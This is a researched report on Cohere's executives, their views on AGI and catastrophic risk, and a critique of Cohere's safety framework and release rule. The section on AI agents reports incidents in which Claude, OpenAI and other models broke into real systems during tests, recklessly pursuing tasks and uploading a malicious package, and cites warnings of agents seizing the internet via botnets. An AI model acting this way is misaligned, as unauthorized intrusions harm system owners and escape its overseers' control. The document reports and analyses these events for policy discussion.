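# Cohere's executives and research leaders beyond its founders, and their stance on AI risk

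## Who runs Cohere besides its founders

Cohere is a Canadian company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, founded it in Toronto in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. The University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* describes all three as former computer science students there. Cohere sells the Command family of language models and North, a system for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Its customers are mostly large firms in closely regulated industries. *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle* (Hemmadi, 2025) names the Royal Bank of Canada, the telecom companies Bell and STC Group, and the American hospital software developer Ensemble Health Partners.

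Banks, hospitals and ministries are often unwilling or legally unable to send their records to another company's servers. Cohere offers them private deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own machines or in an isolated part of a cloud provider's data center. Cohere cannot see what the customer does with the model, so it cannot watch for misuse after delivery and has to do most of its safety checks beforehand. The company markets its products as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a business or government can keep under its own control and its own country's laws.

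Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several large developers are trying to build it, but Cohere's founders have repeatedly said they are not. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Cohere published its own, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (the "Cohere framework"), in February 2025. It gives the chief scientist authority over model releases, so a change in executive titles can also change who makes safety decisions.

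### Martin Kon, president until August 2025

Martin Kon was Cohere's most senior executive outside its three founders for two and a half years. He joined in February 2023 as president and chief operating officer. He had been chief financial officer at YouTube and, before that, a partner at the consulting firms Boston Consulting Group and Oliver Wyman. According to Hemmadi, he oversaw revenue and fundraising, met important clients and investors, and spoke for Cohere at conferences and in meetings with policymakers.

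Kon gave up the presidency in late August 2025, weeks after Cohere raised US$500 million. Josh Gartner, the head of communications, said Kon had decided to step away after leading the company through three large funding rounds in two years. People with knowledge of the matter told Hemmadi that Cohere had discussed his possible departure with investors. Both accounts could be true, though the second suggests that Kon did not make the decision alone.

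Kon gave up his management post to become a senior advisor, and the company said he would remain involved in daily operations. He also kept his seat on the board, which gives him a vote on appointing or dismissing the chief executive and on large transactions.

### The research leaders

Phil Blunsom came to Cohere from the University of Oxford and the AI laboratory DeepMind, and was Cohere's chief scientist. In 2025 the company made him chief technology officer in place of Saurabh Baji, who left. Hemmadi, citing the Canadian technology site BetaKit, describes this as a promotion from chief scientist. That is consistent with Cohere's team page, which in August 2026 listed Blunsom only as chief technology officer and listed nobody as chief scientist.

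Cohere's framework, which gives the chief scientist authority over releases, predates Blunsom's new title. It is unclear from the titles alone whether he still has that authority or whether it has passed to Joelle Pineau, who now leads research.

Pineau became Cohere's first chief AI officer in August 2025. She is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal and an academic member of Mila, the city's AI research institute. In September 2017 she joined Meta to lead a new Montreal laboratory within FAIR, the company's Fundamental AI Research group. She later ran all of FAIR's laboratories, which helped develop Meta's first Llama language models. She left Meta in May 2025, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting a new team to pursue AGI.

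While at Meta, Pineau also became known for work on reproducibility, or whether other researchers can repeat a published result. She led the reproducibility program at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main venues. The program introduced a checklist for authors, encouraged them to submit their code and invited volunteers to try to repeat the results of accepted papers.

Joelle Pineau leads the work on making Cohere's models more capable, advises on new products, and oversees Cohere Labs, the company's open-science research arm, according to *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* (Hemmadi, 2025), published when she was hired. One problem she named in that interview comes from private deployment. Cohere has to make a product work well for each client and keep that client's data confidential, while still learning enough to train better models for everyone. Her research team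 planned to use feedback from the first North installations for this purpose.

Pineau said she had other offers and chose Cohere for its business applications, its emphasis on responsible development and its ability to train large models, which few companies can afford to do. She also wanted to work for a Canadian firm. She thinks the research problems are much the same whether or not a company is aiming at superintelligence.

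Cohere Labs, formerly Cohere For AI, started in 2022. It works on basic problems in machine learning with researchers outside the company and publishes much of its work. Cohere says the lab has more than 4,500 community members and over 100 papers. Sara Hooker led it until September 2025, and announced her departure three days before news of Pineau's appointment. Pineau then took over oversight of the lab, and has since been responsible for both Cohere's commercial models and its open research.

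Cohere added to its research management in May 2026 by buying Reliant AI, a company founded in 2023 that makes data-analysis software for drug developers. Two of Reliant's founders became vice presidents at Cohere, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised Cohere on the purchase. Marc G. Bellemare took charge of modelling in Montreal, and Karl Moritz Hermann, working from Berlin, took charge of adapting the technology to particular industries.

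### Finance, sales and staff

François Chadwick became chief financial officer in August 2025. He was previously a partner at the accounting firm KPMG and, before that, Uber's global head of tax and accounting, according to Hemmadi. Frank O'Dowd is chief revenue and commercial officer, and Nora Beatty is senior vice president for people operations. In August 2026, Cohere's team page listed only these three, Pineau and Blunsom as executives below the founders. None of the five had safety or public policy in their title.

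### What the 2025 reshuffle changed

The changes of summer 2025 coincided with a US$500 million funding round that valued Cohere at US$6.8 billion, up from US$5.5 billion a year earlier. The company had recently passed US$100 million in annualized revenue and expected to reach US$200 million by the end of the year, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. Two Canadian venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led the round. In September, the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management added US$100 million, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported.

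Inovia also gained a board seat. The funding announcement on the website of PSP Investments, a Canadian public-sector pension fund, named Inovia partner Patrick Pichette as an incoming director. In November 2026, members of Canada's Parliament questioned him about his ties to Cohere, The Logic reported.

Research leadership became more concentrated. Before the reshuffle, Blunsom was chief scientist, Baji ran technology and Hooker ran the open-science arm. Afterwards, Pineau ran research and the open-science arm, and Blunsom ran technology. Business management became less concentrated, as Kon's broad portfolio was divided. By August 2026, O'Dowd held the revenue title and Chadwick the finance title, and the team page listed no chief operating officer. Cohere filled that post through a merger.

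### The Aleph Alpha merger

Aleph Alpha, a German company, began as a would-be European rival to OpenAI. In September 2024 it stopped competing to build ever-larger language models and turned to software that could run other companies' models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Schwarz Group, the German conglomerate that owns the retailers Lidl and Kaufland, held around 20 percent of Aleph Alpha and gained increasing influence over its strategy and personnel. A former Lidl executive became co-chief executive in August 2025, and by October the founder, Jonas Andrulis, had to give up the top job. Ilhan Scheer, until then the chief growth officer, became the second co-chief executive.

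Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine. Both call the deal a merger, but the division of shares looks more like a purchase. Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters, citing the German daily *Handelsblatt*, that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent. A person familiar with the deal also told BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger company, was the buyer.

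On 16 September 2026 Cohere announced that the two had signed a definitive agreement, still subject to regulators' approval. The combined company keeps the Cohere name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research center in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees. The agreement also fills two senior posts:

- Scheer becomes chief operating officer, the title that Kon once held, and runs the company's operations worldwide.
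- Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha and its co-chief research officer, becomes chief research officer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026).

Both appointments take effect when the deal closes. Cohere was still "in the final steps" of the acquisition on 29 October, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). On 13 November, Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among four acquisitions it had completed during the year, though it linked to the September signing notice, which still describes regulators' approval as outstanding. Because the November statement is later and comes from the buyer, the deal probably closed in the two weeks between, and Scheer and Weinbach are probably now in their posts.

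With Weinbach's arrival, Cohere has a chief AI officer who leads research, a chief research officer, and a chief technology officer who used to be chief scientist. Weinbach's role overlaps with Pineau's, at least by title. None of the three holds the title that carries authority over releases under Cohere's framework.

### AISLE and the first security chief

AISLE, a startup with Czech roots, builds systems that find and fix security flaws in software without human direction. Cohere announced in October 2026 that it would buy AISLE, and completed the purchase on 13 November. On the same day, Cohere took on the team behind cubic, an AI code-review tool.

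Cohere gave all three of AISLE's co-founders leadership posts. It named Jaya Baloo its first chief information security officer on 12 November, responsible for security across the company. Ondrej Vlcek, as senior vice president, leads a new cybersecurity business with its global center in Prague. Stanislav Fort, as vice president for AI security, leads research on the security of AI systems and joins the team that trains Cohere's main models.

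Of these appointments, Fort's is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass harm, because it puts a specialist in attacks on AI systems inside model training. Security is narrower than safety in this sense, however. Baloo's job is to protect the company's systems and its customers' data, and even if she did it perfectly, a model could still be dangerous in the hands of the customer who runs it. The purchase also adds a capability that needs watching, since a system that finds flaws to repair them could also find them for an attacker.

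### New money and a government shareholder

On 29 October 2026 Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of its Series E, with a target of C$7 billion. Schwarz Group had pledged 500 million euros, about C$800 million, as part of the Aleph Alpha deal. It reshaped Aleph Alpha's management with a minority holding, though its share of the much larger combined company will be smaller.

The Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion to the same round. In March 2025 it had finalized up to C$240 million for Cohere toward a C$725 million project to secure computing capacity in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). Unlike that project funding, the new commitment makes the state a part-owner. It is probably the largest equity investment the federal government has ever made in a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

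The money comes in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping the promises listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). By 2030, Cohere is to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest in research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates. It must also "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies risks from advanced AI.

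The promise about the institute is the only one on the list that concerns safety, and it is vaguer than the others. It continues an existing relationship and requires no particular test, result or publication, while the promises about jobs and computing include figures and a deadline.

It is unclear how much influence the stake carries. Press reports in the months before the announcement valued the combined company at around US$20 billion, or C$27 billion. At that price, C$1.6 billion would buy roughly 5 or 6 percent, too little to control the company by votes. Control would have to come from special terms, such as a board seat, a veto or conditions on the later payments. The published list of promises includes neither a board seat nor a say over model releases, and in November venture capitalists were still asking BetaKit's reporter what milestones and control rights the deal contains. The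 staged payments do give the government some leverage, since it can presumably withhold money if Cohere misses its targets, though the measurable targets are economic.

### The line-up in December 2026

Gomez remains chief executive, alongside his co-founders Frosst and Zhang. The table lists the other leaders, based on Cohere's team page of August 2026 and later appointments, and assumes that the Aleph Alpha deal has closed. Kon and Pichette are on the board, not in management. The source for their seats is the August 2025 announcements, because the team page does not list directors.

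| Leader | Post | Came from | In post since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau | Chief AI officer | Meta (FAIR), McGill | August 2025 |
| Phil Blunsom | Chief technology officer | Cohere's chief scientist; earlier Oxford and DeepMind | 2025 |
| Samuel Weinbach | Chief research officer | Aleph Alpha | Close of the merger, autumn 2026 |
| Ilhan Scheer | Chief operating officer | Aleph Alpha | Close of the merger, autumn 2026 |
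| François Chadwick | Chief financial officer | KPMG, earlier Uber | August 2025 |
| Frank O'Dowd | Chief revenue and commercial officer | – | August 2026 or earlier |
| Nora Beatty | Senior vice president, people operations | – | August 2026 or earlier |
| Jaya Baloo | Chief information security officer | AISLE | November 2026 |
| Ondrej Vlcek | Senior vice president, Cohere Cyber | AISLE | November 2026 |
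| Stanislav Fort | Vice president, AI security | AISLE | November 2026 |
| Marc G. Bellemare | Vice president, modelling | Reliant AI | 2026 |
| Karl Moritz Hermann | Vice president, AI verticalizations | Reliant AI | 2026 |

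## What Cohere's leaders say about AGI and catastrophic risk

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, has discussed AGI and catastrophic risk in several interviews, first at Meta and later at Cohere. She considers AGI a distraction for a company that sells to businesses, and would rather work on harms that researchers can already measure. Sara Hooker, the former head of Cohere Labs, made a similar argument for focusing on measurable harms. Cohere included that argument in its safety framework, and it helps determine which dangers the company checks for before releasing a model.

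### Joelle Pineau

In May 2026 Pineau told the news agency AFP that Cohere's slogan is "ROI (return on investment) over AGI". "We don't spend a lot of time talking about AGI," she said in the interview, which The Star published as *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*. She joked that Cohere might get "a lot more air time" if it joined its rivals in warning of doom. She also complained that some people had made the public "scared of AI as opposed to really understanding the real risks". She said those risks include disruption to jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure. Cohere's customers in finance, health care and government have the same worries, so her list also fits the company's market.

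Her doubts predate her job at Cohere. In 2023, when she was Meta's vice president of AI research, she called the debate about AI wiping out humanity "unhinged", according to Northwest Education's *Meta’s Approach*, a second-hand summary. It is unclear from that word alone whether she objected to the idea itself or to the tone of the debate. Her Meta colleague Yann LeCun used a harsher phrase that year, "preposterously ridiculous", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

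Pineau explained her reasons around 2024 in a podcast interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research*. She called existential scenarios abstract and "very farfetched", and said they make it hard to do good science or good policy. She preferred to work on current harms, such as bias against underrepresented groups, because researchers can measure them and then test remedies. She also said that society, not only the labs, would have to discuss how to handle the most capable models.

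When Joelle Pineau joined Cohere in August 2025, she contrasted it with competitors that are "quite singularly focused on AGI, superintelligence", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau*. She does not object to making models more general. In early 2026, she spoke of "building general intelligence" in Masters of Scale's *The “ChatGPT moment” for agentic AI*, while describing how hard it is to test a model that has to translate, reason and use software tools.

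In the same interview, she discussed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had just become popular with consumers. She expected it to expose new weaknesses, including vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. She argued that developers should release models early and learn quickly, because testing inside a company cannot anticipate everything people will try. She had so far seen agents disappoint business users, but had not seen hostile behavior.

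Later in 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Pineau told the podcast AI Inside that the shutdown was a wake-up call for anyone who depends on a single provider. In that interview she was concerned about losing access to AI, the problem Cohere's "sovereign" products are meant to solve.

### Sara Hooker, Phil Blunsom and Martin Kon

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hooker did not sign it. She told a Toronto conference that June that a statement short enough to read out on a panel was no basis for policy (Brownell, 2023, *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*). She wanted researchers to get better at explaining the present risks and promise of AI to policymakers.

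Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* criticizes rules that some governments had set for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Hooker argued that computation is a poor guide to danger, since smaller models sometimes match or beat larger ones. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously could agree, because the criticism is about one way to identify risky models.

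Blunsom and Kon both held senior posts when Cohere published its framework, but the framework is a company document and does not establish what either man personally thinks about AGI or catastrophic risk.

### Five claims that need separating

Cohere's founders have gone further than Pineau and Hooker. Nick Frosst doubts that larger models will be enough to produce AGI and rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous*. After he spoke at its AI safety school, the Canadian research organization CIFAR (2026) reported that he considers scenarios in which machines escape their servers or become self-aware unrealistic. Aidan Gomez said in 2023 that fears of extinction distract people from "real risks with this technology", Fortune (2023) reported.

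These statements contain five different claims:

| Claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| AGI is a poor goal for a business | Pineau |
| AGI is far off | Frosst in part, since he doubts that larger models alone will produce it |
| Catastrophe is unlikely | Frosst; Pineau came close at Meta when she called the scenarios "farfetched" |
| Catastrophic risk is too poorly measured to guide decisions | Pineau at Meta; Cohere in its framework; Hooker, as a co-author, about biological risk |
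| Talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms | Gomez in 2023; Pineau in 2026 |

Each claim needs its own evidence. AGI could be decades away while a narrower system helps someone carry out a large cyberattack, so we can infer little about catastrophic risk from a distant date for AGI. A poorly measured risk could be large or small. The claim about crowding out depends on how companies and governments spend their time and money, and none of these leaders has tried to show this in the statements above.

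### The argument from weak evidence

The claim about poor measurement is the most carefully argued of the five, and the one Cohere has turned into policy. Some other developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. In its framework, Cohere objects that studies of such abilities often lack a clear account of how harm would occur, or a mature method for testing it. In biology, it says, researchers ignore the steps that come after access to information, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

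For support, Cohere links to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Aidan Peppin, Frosst and Hooker, three of the 13 authors, worked at Cohere or its research lab. The others came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organization) and the French AI developer Mistral. The paper reviews published research and includes no new experiments.

The review covers two ways AI might increase biological risk. A language model might help someone find information and plan an attack, or a specialized biological model might help an expert design something harmful. The authors found no known case where misuse of a specialized model caused real harm, and judged that scarce data and the need for skilled staff limit the danger from these models.

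On language models, they found four studies in which people tried to plan an attack:

- In a 2023 study, three small groups of students used chatbots, and the researchers concluded that the models could help. They had no comparison group using only the internet.
- The research organization RAND randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet with a language model. The plans of those with a model did not score significantly higher.
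- OpenAI tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, meaning a small improvement, without giving the number of participants or full statistics.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. The risk a model adds beyond existing tools is called marginal risk. Pineau co-wrote one of the papers they cite for the concept, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and that no study had connected better information to success in those later steps.

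Cohere's summary of this research is partly wrong. Three of the four studies did compare language models with the internet, so Cohere's complaint that this comparison is missing applies only to the earliest study. Its complaint about later steps was accurate in 2024. The results are also less reassuring than they look, because a study with 45 or 100 participants can miss a modest effect.

The framework also goes beyond the paper's conclusion. Cohere uses biology as an example in a passage that covers nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, none of which the paper reviewed. Peppin and colleagues also warned that it "would be irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of biological risk, which they called a future risk. They urged developers to keep testing each new generation of models.

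### Later evidence from biology

Two controlled studies published in 2026 address the gaps Cohere complained about. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do practical work in a real laboratory, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About 5 percent of the group with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

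*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The two studies support only half of Cohere's argument. Practical laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for beginners, as Peppin and colleagues had expected. But models now help novices with written problems far more than the internet does, so the 2024 finding on information no longer holds. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available in December 2026.

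Other developers did not wait for these results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Neither company said it had proof that its model was that dangerous. All three companies faced much the same uncertain evidence, but Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards until they could show that a model was safe enough without them, while Cohere wants better evidence of danger before it bases its release decisions on such a risk.

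### AI agents that entered real systems

Cohere's framework lists autonomy among the risks that other developers "speculated" about. In the summer of 2026, several developers reported cases of autonomy. OpenAI and Anthropic described incidents in which AI systems got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet, according to Noovo Info's *Ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026), an AFP report.

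Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

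Frosst dismissed the idea of machines escaping their servers weeks before the first of Anthropic's disclosures. In the incidents, models caused intrusions that nobody had requested or authorized. This does not fully contradict him, because a model that uses a connection left open by mistake has not copied itself elsewhere or evaded shutdown.

That behavior meets Cohere's own standard, because several companies have observed it and a developer can measure it by giving an agent a task with clear limits and counting how often the agent exceeds them. The framework also covers it, listing "excessive agency" among the risks of a deployed model. Nobody has observed the catastrophic version, in which such an agent causes mass harm.

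The incidents also expose a weakness in how the framework rates cyber risk. Cohere considers harm from malware unlikely in businesses because employers control what their staff may do with company software. Cohere assumes a malicious user, but Anthropic's tests involved none, and rules for employees would not have stopped the models.

The incidents involved other companies' models, and Cohere often installs its own in isolated environments. Isolation reduces the danger, but Anthropic's testers also thought their models were isolated. Gomez now treats the wider threat as real. In September 2026 he wrote in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better".

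### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

The main objection to Cohere's approach is that observation comes too late if the first serious case is a catastrophe. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event a million times worse than an ordinary failure, the expected harm is a thousand times that of an ordinary failure that is certain to happen. A company that prepares for such an event only after seeing it will have ignored the larger danger.

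Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument of this kind in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could have done catastrophic damage (quoted in Downes, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was extrapolating from a smaller event, which is the kind of evidence Cohere distrusts.

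Pineau's advice to release early and learn quickly works best when early failures are small, visible and reversible. Cohere cannot see failures in private deployments, where the framework leaves monitoring to the customer. Failures are also harder to reverse in the models whose weights it publishes, because it cannot take back downloaded copies.

Cohere's best available reply is that a dangerous ability can be "measurable" in a laboratory before anyone has used it to do harm, so the company's standard does not require waiting for a disaster. Cohere could add that the one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and that invented probabilities can justify almost any restriction. A threshold based on a bad test may also give false confidence or use up money that would have fixed a known security flaw.

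This is a reasonable defense of the standard, but it commits Cohere to running the tests. If Cohere doesn't measure a measurable ability, it is partly responsible for the weak evidence. Testing is most needed for autonomous hacking, where real incidents have already occurred and developers already have workable tests.

### Cohere's answer to the calls for a slowdown

These arguments became a public dispute in 2026. In June Anthropic called for the major developers to have the option of slowing or temporarily suspending their work, according to Noovo Info's *Le patron d’Anthropic appelle à ralentir la vitesse de développement de l’IA* (2026). In July employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement eventually gathered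 1,386 signatures. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown.

Gomez responded for Cohere on 13 September. He wrote that he does not downplay the risks and that AI needs guardrails, but he accused the largest developers of using fear to form a "cartel" that would set the rules for everyone else. He compared their plans with the American credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

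Others shared his suspicion. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026).

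The comparison with rating agencies is a good argument against letting a few companies choose their own examiners. It does not show that the danger is small or that a slowdown run by governments would be a mistake. The word "cartel" also fits the employees' statement poorly, since the employees asked for government support and an international effort. Cohere has a commercial interest here too, because it competes with the companies Gomez criticized and would suffer from rules designed around them.

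*AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Gomez continued the argument that week at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference, where he challenged predictions of doom. A L'Écho de Laval headline from the same days, *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026), attributed to Cohere the view that companies should not regulate themselves on AI safety. That view is in tension with the company's own framework, which leaves the final decision on a release to a Cohere executive.

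Pineau's interview with AFP came before the employees' statement and Amodei's essay, so her remarks about people being scared of AI were not a response to either. Nothing she said in the interview shows that she agrees with Gomez's accusation of a cartel.

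## How the Cohere framework decides that a model may be released

Cohere published version 1.0 of its framework on 11 February 2025. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) summarized its approach in three principles:

- Evidenced risks: Cohere concentrates on dangers that are "known, measured, or observable".
- Assessed in context: it judges a danger by how Cohere and its customers use the model.
- Holistically managed: safety and security work runs through the whole development of a model, from the training data onward.

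The framework itself has "measurable" in place of "measured". The word is broader, since it could include an ability that nobody has tested yet.

The framework has five components: risk identification, risk assessment and mitigation, risk assurance (tests that check whether the safeguards work), transparency, and research with outside groups. The decision to release a model depends on the first three. Under the other two, Cohere promises to publish documentation, support independent researchers and contribute to industry standards.

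### Rating a harm in its setting

When Cohere prepares a new version of Command, staff first list the ways the model could cause harm. Someone might misuse it deliberately, for example to commit a cybercrime, or it might harm someone during ordinary use by giving a wrong answer. Staff also look for ways someone could attack the model itself, such as stealing it or tampering with its training data. They draw on public catalogues of known attacks, including one from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks software vulnerabilities.

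Cohere then rates each harm for likelihood and severity in the place where a customer uses the model. It gives four examples:

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | A model summarizes résumés for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | A model writes code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
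| Malware | A user asks a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

In the résumé example, an unfair summary could keep one applicant from getting a job. If many employers used the same model, a group of people could lose opportunities. The low likelihood assigned to malware depends on employers' controls, and Cohere acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

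Cohere gives weak reasons for its ratings. It rates discrimination as likely because there is a large body of research on it, but the amount of research shows how much attention a harm has received, not how often it happens. The same reasoning would give a low rating to any harm that researchers have only begun to study. Cohere calls the ratings illustrative. It gives no rule for combining likelihood with severity and does not say what its staff must do in response to a given rating.

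### Safeguards from the training data to the customer

Cohere's safeguards start with the training data. Staff record where each dataset came from, how they processed it and who may open it. They clean the data, and rebalance it when it underrepresents some groups or contains too many harmful patterns. Cohere also tightly restricts access to the weights of unreleased models, because anyone who stole them could run the models without the company's controls.

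During development, red teams look for weaknesses by trying to make the model misbehave. Cohere names the American standards agency NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as possible outside participants. In one exercise, testers reworded the safety instructions to see whether the model would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into a permanent test and ran it on later versions. Before a major release, an independent firm also runs a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break in, on the software packages Cohere uses to deliver its models.

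Customers can then choose guardrails, which Cohere calls Safety Modes. The "strict" mode bars profanity, explicit content and violence, and might suit an employer that gives the model to a large workforce. The "contextual" mode allows more, so that a teacher or journalist can ask about a violent event in history. Cohere tests whether its models' responses comply with the chosen mode.

Cohere also tries to limit over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request as if it were dangerous. Over-refusal can be discriminatory, for example if a model declines to summarize non-English résumés more often than English ones. This is one of the framework's best observations, because a company that counted only harmful answers would miss this kind of discrimination.

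Cohere is also right to test models in the languages its customers use, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Command A+, released in May 2026, supports 48 languages, up from 23 in Command A, so thorough testing now takes much more work. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, is still studying the problem and includes an October 2026 paper on safety and refusal in African languages in its *Research Papers*.

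Data security is the most concrete part of the framework, and an auditor can check much of what Cohere promises about it. Cohere requires multi-factor authentication, limits which systems each employee can access, and pays outsiders who report security flaws. It aligns these controls with SOC 2 Type II, a standard under which auditors test whether a company's security measures work over a period of months.

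### The release rule

Shortly before launch, Cohere's modelling team runs a final evaluation of performance and safety. Staff must investigate and mitigate any regression, meaning a score worse than an earlier version's. Cohere considers a model ready when the tests show "no significant regressions" compared with previously launched versions. It calls this its "bright line" for acceptable risk.

Developers who improve a model at one task often accidentally make it worse at another. The rule addresses this problem, since comparing a model with its previous version is an easy way to notice. One test Cohere names is BOLD, which checks for bias in the text a model writes. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* describes a run of nearly 24,000 prompts about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology, and reports little bias in either model.

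Cohere gives no number for "significant", so two people could easily look at the same results and reach different decisions, which a bright line should prevent. The rule also compares a new model only with the old one and sets no minimum score, so a model that is exactly as unsafe as the old one passes.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests, and each new version's refusal rate is 0.9 percentage points lower than the last. If Cohere treats any drop of less than 1 point as insignificant, all ten of the next releases pass the check. The tenth, however, refuses only 81 of every 100 harmful requests and answers 19, almost twice as many as the 10 answered by the original model.

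Cohere has two possible defenses. First, it compares a new model with earlier "versions", which could include more than the latest one. If staff compare each release with the best earlier score, the second release fails because it is 1.8 points lower. Second, Cohere promises to mitigate any regression it finds, which could include a drop of 0.9 points. But it does not specify which earlier version counts or how much of a loss staff must recover. A fixed minimum would be simpler. With a floor of 88, the third release would fail at 87.3.

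"Significant" could also mean statistically significant, or too large to be a likely result of chance. Whether a loss counts as significant would then depend heavily on the number of prompts in the test. If the hypothetical test has 1,000 prompts and Cohere uses the common 95 percent standard, two equally safe versions could differ by about 2.6 points by chance, so a real loss of 0.9 points would usually go unnoticed. With 24,000 prompts, about as many as in BOLD, the margin shrinks to roughly 0.5 points and the same loss would probably be detected.

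### New abilities between versions

A check that catches every regression can still miss a dangerous new ability. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model scored 25 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, up from 3 percent for an earlier model, Command A Reasoning. On a simulated customer-service test for a telecom company, the score rose from 37 to 85 percent. The release rule counts both increases as improvements.

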